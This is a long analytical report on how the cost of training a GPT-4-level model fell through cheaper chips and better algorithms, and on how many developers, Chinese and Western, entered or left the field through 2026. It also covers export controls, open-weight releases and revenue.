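Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so at 35% utilization it runs at about 109 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training would take 1.9 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 53 million chip-hours, which is close to the 57 million calculated from leaked details.

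| Chip and year | Peak speed × utilization | Chip-hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 2022 | 312 trillion × 35% | 53 million | $1.71 | $91 million |
| H100, 2023 | 990 trillion × 40% | 15 million | $3 | $44 million |
| H100, late 2024 | 990 trillion × 40% | 15 million | $2 | $29 million |

The A100 price comes from a check that Cottier and colleagues made on BLOOM, an open model from 2022. They estimated that renting 1,161,261 chip-hours would cost $1.99 million at cloud companies' rates for three-year commitments. Those rates are below list prices, but quotes they had requested from cloud companies suggested that large customers pay less than list price. The $3 is Epoch AI's figure for 2023, and the $2 is what DeepSeek assumed at the end of 2024 for the H800, a version of the H100 sold in China.

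The cost of the same computation therefore fell by about two-thirds without any improvement in training methods. The saving came first from a faster chip that cost less than twice as much to rent, and then from a fall in the rental price. Better utilization contributed little. BLOOM's developers reached 48% of peak speed in 2022, higher than either figure in the table.

A forecaster could have predicted some of this. Cottier and colleagues use a long-run trend in which the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 38% a year. At that rate, it would slightly more than double between mid-2022 and the end of 2024.

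### Getting more from each operation

A developer in late 2024 had no need to repeat GPT-4's computation. Algorithmic efficiency had improved, and the best-known estimate of how fast is from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard texts, where the test is how well a model predicts the next word. They started from a scaling law, in which prediction error L falls as the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D grow:

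L = A / N^α + B / D^β

They then assumed that each parameter and each word of text counted for more every year, and estimated the yearly increase that best explained the results. The compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year, which most people round to three.

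If the compute needed falls g-fold a year, then t years after GPT-4's release a developer could match it with

2.1 × 10^25 / g^t

DeepSeek-V3 was released in December 2024, about 1.8 years after GPT-4's release in March 2023. With g = 3, the compute needed to match GPT-4 falls sevenfold over that time, to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It falls to 7 × 10^24 FLOP at the slow end of the interval for g and 1 × 10^24 FLOP at the fast end.

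The estimate has limits here because it covers only pretraining, its data end in the year GPT-4 came out, and it measures how well models predict Wikipedia articles rather than how well they pass exams or write programs.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek (2024) published enough about its V3 model to test the estimate. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token passes through only part of the network. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, that is

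6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or 16% of GPT-4's training compute. The prediction from a threefold yearly gain was 3 × 10^24.

DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, nearly all of them for pretraining, and priced them at $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million. The published numbers are consistent with each other, though many people thought the total was too low to be true. Pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 operations and 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, or 35% of its 16-bit peak. That rate is ordinary, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, where the peak is twice as high.

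The $5.576 million covers only one successful run, however. DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the compute for developing a model costs 1.2 to 4 times as much as the final run, which would make the total about $7 million to $22 million if DeepSeek was typical. That total excludes staff and the training of R1, the reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3. The figure is also based on renting chips. Buying DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would have cost about $70 million, at the roughly $35,000 per chip that Epoch AI allows for an H100 with servers and networking.

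The rental cost of the final training run, measured the same way for both models, fell from $91 million for GPT-4 to $5.6 million for V3, a factor of 16. The amount of compute fell by a factor of 6.4, and the price of each operation fell by a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, better methods and data account for two-thirds of the saving and cheaper computing for one-third.

### How fast efficiency really improved

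The prediction came close to V3's actual compute partly by luck. V3 scored seven points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, so a model that only equalled GPT-4 should have needed less compute.

How much less compute a GPT-4 equivalent would have needed depends on how steeply capability rises with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated this with the method behind the index, comparing models of different sizes within each of three Llama families and assuming that each family's models share a training recipe. By its average estimate, gaining seven index points takes about six times as much compute. If that holds for V3, a GPT-4 equivalent in December 2024 would have needed only about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would mean efficiency had been improving nearly eightfold a year.

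Their own estimate was a sixfold yearly gain for the most capable models and a ninefold yearly gain for the most efficient ones. Both figures are very uncertain because the three model families give different results. For the most capable models, Llama 2 implies a fourfold yearly gain and Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain, a difference they could not explain.

| Estimate | Based on | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute to match GPT-4 in December 2024 |
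|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3x (about 2–5x) | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Amodei, 2025 | His own guess | 4x | 2 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmarks, most capable models | 6x (1–50x) | 9 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmarks, most efficient models | 9x (3–40x) | 4 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Models of 2023–2025, including post-training | 16–60x | 10^22 to 10^23 |

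*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) includes Amodei's guess and another estimate of about threefold, which is based on the falling prices of open models.

The highest figures are from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. It fits a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. These models are the right group for studying followers, but they are also likely to include some that developers tuned for benchmarks or trained on a stronger model's answers. One reader who commented on it found a yearly fall of 16- to 26-fold reasonable for the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but thought this overstated progress in catching up more generally.

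The upper figure is hard to believe for the period after GPT-4. It implies that by December 2024 someone could have matched GPT-4 with about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or less than $25,000 of computing at DeepSeek's rates. Nobody is known to have come close to doing it with so little. A gain of threefold to tenfold a year fits V3 better. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives roughly the same range, several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

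A single yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe efficiency gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. The largest gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer that current language models use, and this gain grew with scale. In their experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimated by extrapolation that the difference was 77-fold for the training runs of 2017.

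They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than it has helped small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this and considers an extreme version, in which a better algorithm adds nothing until a developer has enough compute to use it.

This finding may not hold for models as large as GPT-4, because Gundlach and colleagues tested models with fewer than 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller. The two changes that account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct were the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Both were public before GPT-4 came out, so they can't explain much of what followed. But if later gains also depended on scale, V3's efficiency was much more available to a company with two thousand good chips than to a university group with twenty. That would fit the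 record, in which efficiency helped more companies match GPT-4 but nobody on the index did so on a hobbyist's budget.

### More developers, and better leaders

In November 2023, when OpenAI still had no rival at GPT-4's level, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained how both prices could move at once. If a developer invests i dollars, hardware turns them into operations and algorithms turn the operations into performance p:

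p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is the number of operations the money buys and f_a is the performance those operations produce. Both improve over time. Under the "access effect", a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The paper's example is an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Under the "performance effect", the same money buys better performance, so the developers who spend the most also move ahead.

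A forecaster who considered only the access effect would expect the leaders' advantage to disappear, while one who considered only the leaders' growing budgets would expect the followers never to catch up. The paper gives no dates or numbers of developers, so only the direction of its predictions can be scored.

Both effects happened as described, since more developers reached GPT-4's level while the top score on the index kept rising. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that with training compute held constant, capability would have risen by about 0.3 of its units a year, compared with 0.55 at the frontier. This suggests that efficiency accounted for about 7 of the 13 index points gained each year, although the figure could be anywhere from 2 to 12.

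A developer that kept training with GPT-4's compute would therefore have improved every year and still fallen about six points further behind. This is the paper's third prediction. The basic model assumes that investment stays constant, that all developers get the same efficiency gains, and that they can use only the models they train. When Pilz and colleagues relaxed these assumptions, they expected the leaders to get further ahead, because large investors were raising their spending fastest and had started to keep their methods secret.

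That prediction has been less accurate. Spending did diverge, but the best open-weight models did not fall further behind the best closed ones. One likely reason is that the second tier also advanced. Meta and xAI raised their spending about as fast as the leaders, and DeepSeek published its methods for anyone to use. The paper lists several other ways a lead can shrink, including staff changing employers, rivals finding the same improvement independently, and leaders releasing their models' parameters. It treats these as qualifications to the main trend, but for followers they seem to have mattered about as much as the trend did.

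### Why a compute threshold misses capable developers

A fixed compute threshold and a fixed capability drift apart as efficiency improves. GPT-4 took about 2.1 times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. With a threefold gain a year, the compute needed to match it falls to the threshold after

ln 2.1 / ln 3 ≈ 0.68 years

or about eight months, in November 2023. By that estimate, an efficient developer could already have matched GPT-4 without crossing the threshold when EU negotiators reached their deal in December 2023. If efficiency improved at the slowest rate in the interval, the date moves to mid-2024.

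A count of the developers as capable as GPT-4 at the end of 2024 would have missed Alibaba, DeepSeek and Microsoft if it had relied on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Those three were a third of the developers that matched GPT-4 on the index. DeepSeek's V3 was trained with only a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

The gap has probably widened since. If the same threefold trend continued, matching GPT-4 in June 2026 would have taken about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a seventeenth of the threshold. At DeepSeek's rates, that compute would have cost about $1 million, again excluding research and staff costs.

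Regulators can't fix this by moving the compute threshold. It would have to rise severalfold a year to keep up with the frontier, as Heim and Koessler recommended, but fall threefold a year or more to keep covering every model as capable as GPT-4. A threshold that fell that fast would soon cover hundreds of models of little interest. Forecasts of how many models would cross 10^25 FLOP were reasonable forecasts of large training runs, but a poor guide to how many developers would have a particular capability.

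### How much each factor explains

Forecasters underestimated how many developers would match GPT-4, but the training compute of the first models to do so suggests that overlooking efficiency was not the reason.

| Developer | First model at GPT-4's level on the index | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | 76% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | 76% |
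| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 181% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 100% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 38% |
| xAI | Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 143% |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | Not on the list above 10^25 | Probably under half |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 16% |

Five of the eight rivals used at least three-quarters as much compute as OpenAI had for GPT-4, and two used considerably more. The estimates for Anthropic and Google, and partly the one for Mistral, are based on benchmark scores, so they were almost bound to be somewhat close to GPT-4's. The estimates for Meta and xAI, which are the two highest, are much more certain.

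Investors' willingness to pay therefore explains most of the first wave. At $2 to $3 per H100-hour, the five each spent roughly $20 million to $80 million on their final runs. GPT-4's cost had sounded prohibitive in 2023, although Google and Meta could easily afford it and Anthropic was then trying to raise at least $300 million. Even with 2022 chips and methods, most of the eight could have afforded the $91 million cost.

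Cheaper chips were the second most important factor for this group. By late 2024, they had cut the cost of a training run of GPT-4's size by about two-thirds, which must have helped Mistral much more than Google.

Better methods and data mattered more for the later and poorer entrants. Without them, V3 would have cost DeepSeek at least six times as much to train, and it is doubtful that a company with 2,048 chips could have trained it at all. At V3's pace, a run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have occupied the whole cluster for nearly a year, while V3's pretraining took less than two months.

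Nobody yet knows how much of that saving came from algorithms and how much from data. Epoch AI suspects that better training data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Some of that data is the output of other models, as it was for Phi-4 and V3. But training on such output, called distillation, can't explain the whole saving, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly beat GPT-4 and cost no more, and Amodei said that its training involved no larger or more expensive model.

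Distillation probably did more to reduce the cost of running models than the cost of training them. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters, against a reported 1.8 trillion for the original GPT-4, and lists distillation among the reasons. The estimate is rough because Epoch AI inferred it from the speed and price at which OpenAI sold the model's output. Yet GPT-4o took nearly twice as much compute to train as GPT-4, because developers had learned to train smaller models on far more text. Anyone who assumed that training costs fell as fast as the price of GPT-4-level answers in 2024 would have overestimated how easy it was to enter the market.

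## Who entered, who left and what decided it

By June 2026 at least 19 developers had passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index or on Chatbot Arena. Five of them did not exist at the start of 2023, and seven are Chinese. A natural guess in 2023 was that the future field would be that year's leaders plus or minus a few, which was fair for the frontier but poor for GPT-4-class models. Only one of the 19 has probably stopped training large models, although outside money pays for much of the others' work.

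### The entrants

The table sorts the 19 by type and adds four developers that qualify only on compute.

| Type | Passed GPT-4 on the index or Chatbot Arena | On the 10^25 FLOP list only |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups outside China | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, Cohere, AI21 Labs, Reka AI | Inflection |
| Large technology firms outside China | Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | None |
| Chinese start-ups | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, 01.AI | None |
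| Large Chinese firms | Alibaba, Tencent | ByteDance, Huawei |
| State-owned firms | None | Aramco |

The quickest start-ups took about a year and a half to match GPT-4. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and launched Grok-2 17 months later. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in April 2023 and released Mistral Large 2 after 15 months. Meta was no faster despite its size, taking 17 months to go from the first LLaMA to Llama 3.1-405B. OpenAI had taken more than seven years from its founding to release GPT-4, but it had no existing model of that level to aim for.

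The new companies hired many of their researchers from the leading developers, and venture investors supplied the money. Mistral raised nearly €500 million in its first year and rented its chips. xAI raised $6 billion in one round in May 2024. It rented chips at first, then built its own data centre.

DeepSeek was founded in 2023 without venture capital. Its first funder was High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. Zhipu AI, which Tsinghua University incubated, took longer to get from its founding to GLM-4. It presented its first large language model in August 2022, before ChatGPT, and GLM-4 followed 17 months later. Liu and Han's *Cover Story* (2025) put the company's value at over 20 billion yuan ($2.7 billion), when it was about five years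 old and had nearly 1,000 employees.

Large technology firms could pay for training out of profits and already ran data centres. Nvidia and Huawei also design their own AI chips. Amazon had money and chips but recruited some of its researchers from outside, hiring the founders of the start-up Adept in June 2024. It announced its first Nova models that December, probably too soon for the new hires to have contributed much.

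Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, is the weakest case, because no public test seems to show that its Metabrain model matched GPT-4. States have mattered far more as investors in other companies.

Some recent entrants are large Chinese companies from other industries, such as Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, and Meituan, which is best known for food delivery. Meituan claimed in 2026 to have trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (Fortune, 2026). Both companies very probably have GPT-4-class models, although neither had an index score by June 2026.

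No American start-up younger than xAI had a score by then either, though not for lack of funding. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) reports that investors had given billions of dollars to new companies run by well-known AI executives. Axios thought these companies would still struggle, because competing at the frontier takes enormous compute, access to data and years of losses.

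### The exits

Four start-ups gave up training the largest models in 2024, and each time a much bigger company took on founders or staff.

| Company | Date | Where people went | What the company did next | Had it matched GPT-4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2024 | Microsoft | Its own models for businesses | Probably |
| Adept | June 2024 | Amazon | Carried on under a new chief executive | No evidence |
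| Character.AI | August 2024 | Google | Chatbots that rely largely on open-weight models | No evidence |
| 01.AI | December 2024 | Alibaba | Smaller models for particular industries | Yes, on Chatbot Arena |

Inflection left the competition in the same month it released Inflection-2.5, which Willison had listed among GPT-4's rivals. Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* announced that two of the company's three founders were leaving to start Microsoft AI. A year later the new chief executive, Sean White, told Tech Brew (2025) that the company had a new family of models but would not join a race to build systems with 500,000 or a million graphics processors.

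Adept had raised over $410 million (Bensinger, 2024, *Amazon nabs SF startup Adept’s cofounders to bolster AI efforts*), more than four times what it would have cost to rent the chips for GPT-4's final training run. Yet in a blog post quoted by GeekWire, Adept wrote that its original plan would have meant "spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models". The price of one training run is a poor guide to how much money a developer needs, because the developer soon has to pay for the next run.

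Character.AI's founders returned to Google in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Karandeep Anand, who later became chief executive of Character.AI, said the company "gave up" on the founders' aspirations and now relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek's and Meta's Llama. According to Futurism, Character.AI had always struggled to earn revenue.

01.AI's exit is the best documented. In October 2024 its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, told TMTPost (2024) that high costs might leave fewer and fewer companies doing pretraining. But he thought "financing and chips will not be a problem" for China's six leading start-ups if they had the talent and determination.

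Two months later his own company broke up its pretraining team. In KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*, Lee said that only technology giants could afford very large models. Staff who wanted to keep building them could move to a joint laboratory led by Alibaba, a major investor in 01.AI.

Accounts differ on how complete the break was. TechNode (2025) cites a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that 01.AI laid off its whole pretraining and infrastructure teams. Lee denied selling the teams to Alibaba. In an interview reposted by Longport, he said 01.AI had kept a small training team and was working on a second version of Yi-Lightning, its best model. He set Yi-Lightning's scale as the upper limit for future training. In principle, that limit still allowed GPT-4-class models, but 01.AI does not seem to have released a large model since.

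Other companies retreated less visibly. In October 2024, KrASIA relayed a report that two of the six start-ups known as China's "AI tigers" had cut back pretraining. It did not name the two, though 01.AI, one of the six, may have been among them. Three others, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and Moonshot, later had GPT-4-class scores on the index.

Amazon is the clearest case of withdrawal since 2024, though it has withdrawn only partly. The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* relays a report that Amazon stopped developing most of the Nova range, including the flagship Nova Premier, and closed the laboratory it had set up around people from Adept. Amazon moved the resources to another research group, which was preparing a new foundation model for late 2026.

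### Cumulative and active counts

The number of active developers depends on how much training a developer must still do to count as active. In early 2025 Inflection and 01.AI both said they still made their own models, so neither had left under the loosest rule. The next table lists them as having left because they had publicly given up on larger training runs. It lists Amazon as active because Amazon was working on a new model. All the figures are this report's own counts.

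| Who counts, late 2026 | Cumulative | Left | Unclear | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At GPT-4's level on the index | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Past GPT-4 on the index or Chatbot Arena, fine-tuners removed | 19 | 1 | 3 | 15–18 |
| On the mid-2025 list above 10^25 FLOP | 12 | 1 | 1 | 10–11 |
| On any of these lists, plus Xiaomi and Meituan | 25 | 2 | 4 | 19–23 |

The unclear cases are AI21 Labs, Cohere, Reka AI and Aramco, whose recent large-scale training is poorly documented, though Cohere is very likely still active. xAI has merged with SpaceX, but this doesn't change the count. The bottom row is still a minimum, since Baidu and StepFun probably belong in it too.

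Most would-be entrants failed early, but those that reached GPT-4's level have mostly stayed. The table omits Adept and Character.AI because neither is known to have matched GPT-4, so the small number of exits understates how many companies tried and gave up. A Caixin cover story republished by Global Neighbours describes a "hundred-model war" in China in 2023 that had left a handful of leading start-ups by May 2026. An analyst describes the same consolidation in South China Morning Post's *China’s AI ‘hundred model’ war shifts to enterprise value, JPMorgan says*.

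Lee predicted a harsher shakeout in Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025). He expected only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance to survive in China, and thought the United States might have four leaders: xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He gave no date, so he could still be right. But more than a year later, Moonshot and Z.ai were among the eight developers nearest the frontier, and MiniMax was still releasing models.

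### Export controls

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, five months before GPT-4 came out. Seven of the 19 developers that matched GPT-4 were still Chinese. By September 2025 about a quarter of the large-scale models known to Epoch AI came from China, and that share had been growing.

Matching GPT-4 does not take many chips by the standards of a large company, which is one reason US export controls did not stop Chinese developers from doing it. DeepSeek's owner, High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. Nvidia then made the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips to comply with the rules. It sold the H800 there until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of these chips. The controls made training harder, but they came too late and had too many gaps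 to stop a run of that size.

Chinese chips have become a partial substitute. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on its own Ascend processors, and Meituan claims it used only Chinese-made chips for its 1.6-trillion-parameter model. The analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune that this "would have been inconceivable in October 2022". If Meituan's model is a mixture of experts like DeepSeek-V3, its parameter count is a poor guide to its training compute.

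Most of China's AI industry has not switched away from Nvidia. Epoch AI read over 1,600 job postings from six Chinese AI companies and found that the companies still relied on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, also describes an industry that has to build around limited compute.

The controls probably mattered more for keeping up with the frontier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It is hard to know how much of that gap export controls caused, because the Chinese companies also had much less money. Lee mainly cited cost when he explained why 01.AI had stopped. He mentioned technology restrictions only as a reason for China to keep training large models.

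### Open weights and the choice to train

Open-weight releases help new developers catch up, but they also give companies less reason to become developers. Lee held that a company should not insist on pretraining once its results were no better than open models. Character.AI went further and began using other companies' models. By 2026, an application company could download a model better than GPT-4, so it needed a special reason to train its own GPT-4-class model.

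Developers that release their weights also create their own competitors. 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, summarizes an Epoch AI report on one case. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash and at the same time offered the model at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Other companies were selling the model within hours.

| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter | At the start | 15 September |
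|---|---|---|
| Competing sellers | 12 after one day | 26, of which 8 were cheaper than Z.ai |
| Z.ai's share of the model's use | 88% | 22% |

Total use of the model grew by 17% over those 20 days, while the amount Z.ai handled fell by 70%. DeepSeek has the same problem. The report estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

Companies still have reasons to release weights. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a US government commission on China, describes a Chinese strategy of winning through wide adoption instead of a single breakthrough model, but leaves open whether Chinese companies prefer this strategy or have no better choice. Alibaba has a clearer reason, because it sells cloud computing. Its chief executive said that open models increase demand for that business. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services reached $7.1 billion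 in the second quarter of 2026.

Start-ups without a cloud business have begun looking for other ways to get paid. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a licence that requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models and has over $20 million in annual revenue. Moonshot reportedly wants up to 30% of what the large American clouds earn from K3. The licence may be hard to enforce, since US copyright normally requires a human author and an automated process produces the weights. If these agreements fail, more start-ups may keep their best models closed, which would help them survive but make it harder for others to follow.

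### Revenue

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that six leading Chinese companies together earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) reports that Rhodium Group, a US research firm, reached nearly the same result for seven companies, with combined revenue of $10.7 billion. The two estimates share several figures, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

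The table combines figures from 凤凰网, China Money Network and 张. Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service.

| Company | Annualized revenue, mid-2026 | Valuation as a multiple of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 21 | 65% |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 34 | Not given |
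| ByteDance | $4 billion | Not given | Not given |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | Not given | Not given |
| Z.ai | $1.6–1.8 billion | 46 | 26% |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | 50 | Not given |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | Not given | 18% |
| DeepSeek | $0.5–1 billion | 163 | 45% |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover access to their models, so they leave out much of what AI adds to advertising and other cloud sales. But the American companies were also growing fast, and 10% may already have been too high by October.

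The gap is wider after costs. At these margins, Anthropic would have about $42 billion a year left for research, training and everything else, and Z.ai would have about $0.4 billion, a hundredth as much. Low prices and unpaid use both contribute to the gap. MiniMax's consumer apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, of whom about 6% paid, and the apps' gross margin was 4.7%.

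Revenue is nearly as concentrated among start-ups in general. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* cites an analysis in which OpenAI and Anthropic take 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, leaving roughly $9 billion for the other 32. Yet the two companies together were still spending over $30 billion a year more than they earned, mostly because of training costs, so their survival did not depend on revenue alone.

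### Cheap entry or subsidized entry

The list of entrants may be long because matching GPT-4 was easier than people had thought, or because investors and governments paid for it, in which case the number will fall when they stop. The timing of the Chinese start-ups' fundraising favours the first explanation, at least for how they entered. According to 凤凰网, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) from private investors in 2025, and 179 billion yuan ($27 billion), including stock market listings, in the first eight months of 2026. All four had matched GPT-4 by February 2026, so most of the money came too late to have paid for it.

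The new money is for continuing to compete, and here the second explanation is much stronger. Investors value DeepSeek at 163 times its revenue, which makes sense only if they expect enormous growth. There has been some real growth in the industry, with Z.ai's annualized revenue rising from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August. But a start-up with a gross margin of 18% or 26% cannot fund ever larger training runs from its sales.

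State funds and related institutions supplied about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. In chips and servers, state investors and mostly state-owned banks supplied over 60%. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the national chip fund was invited to invest in DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* compares this investment with the state capital that built up China's solar and electric-car industries. It also describes signs of a bubble, with money arriving faster than companies can use it.

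States are customers too, but Z.ai has become less dependent on them. Custom installations, many of them for government bodies, state-owned companies and banks, fell from 73.7% of its revenue in 2025 to 13.5% in the first half of 2026.

A funding squeeze can affect large companies too. Alibaba's investment spending rose by 75% in the second quarter of 2026 while its net profit fell by 75%, and it then raised about $10.2 billion by selling shares, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Still, unlike Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax, Alibaba has other businesses to fall back on.

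A loss of funding would not shrink the field to its 2023 size. If those three, DeepSeek and Mistral all stopped training, seven of the twelve developers on the index would remain. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped too, five would remain, all part of larger companies: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and xAI.
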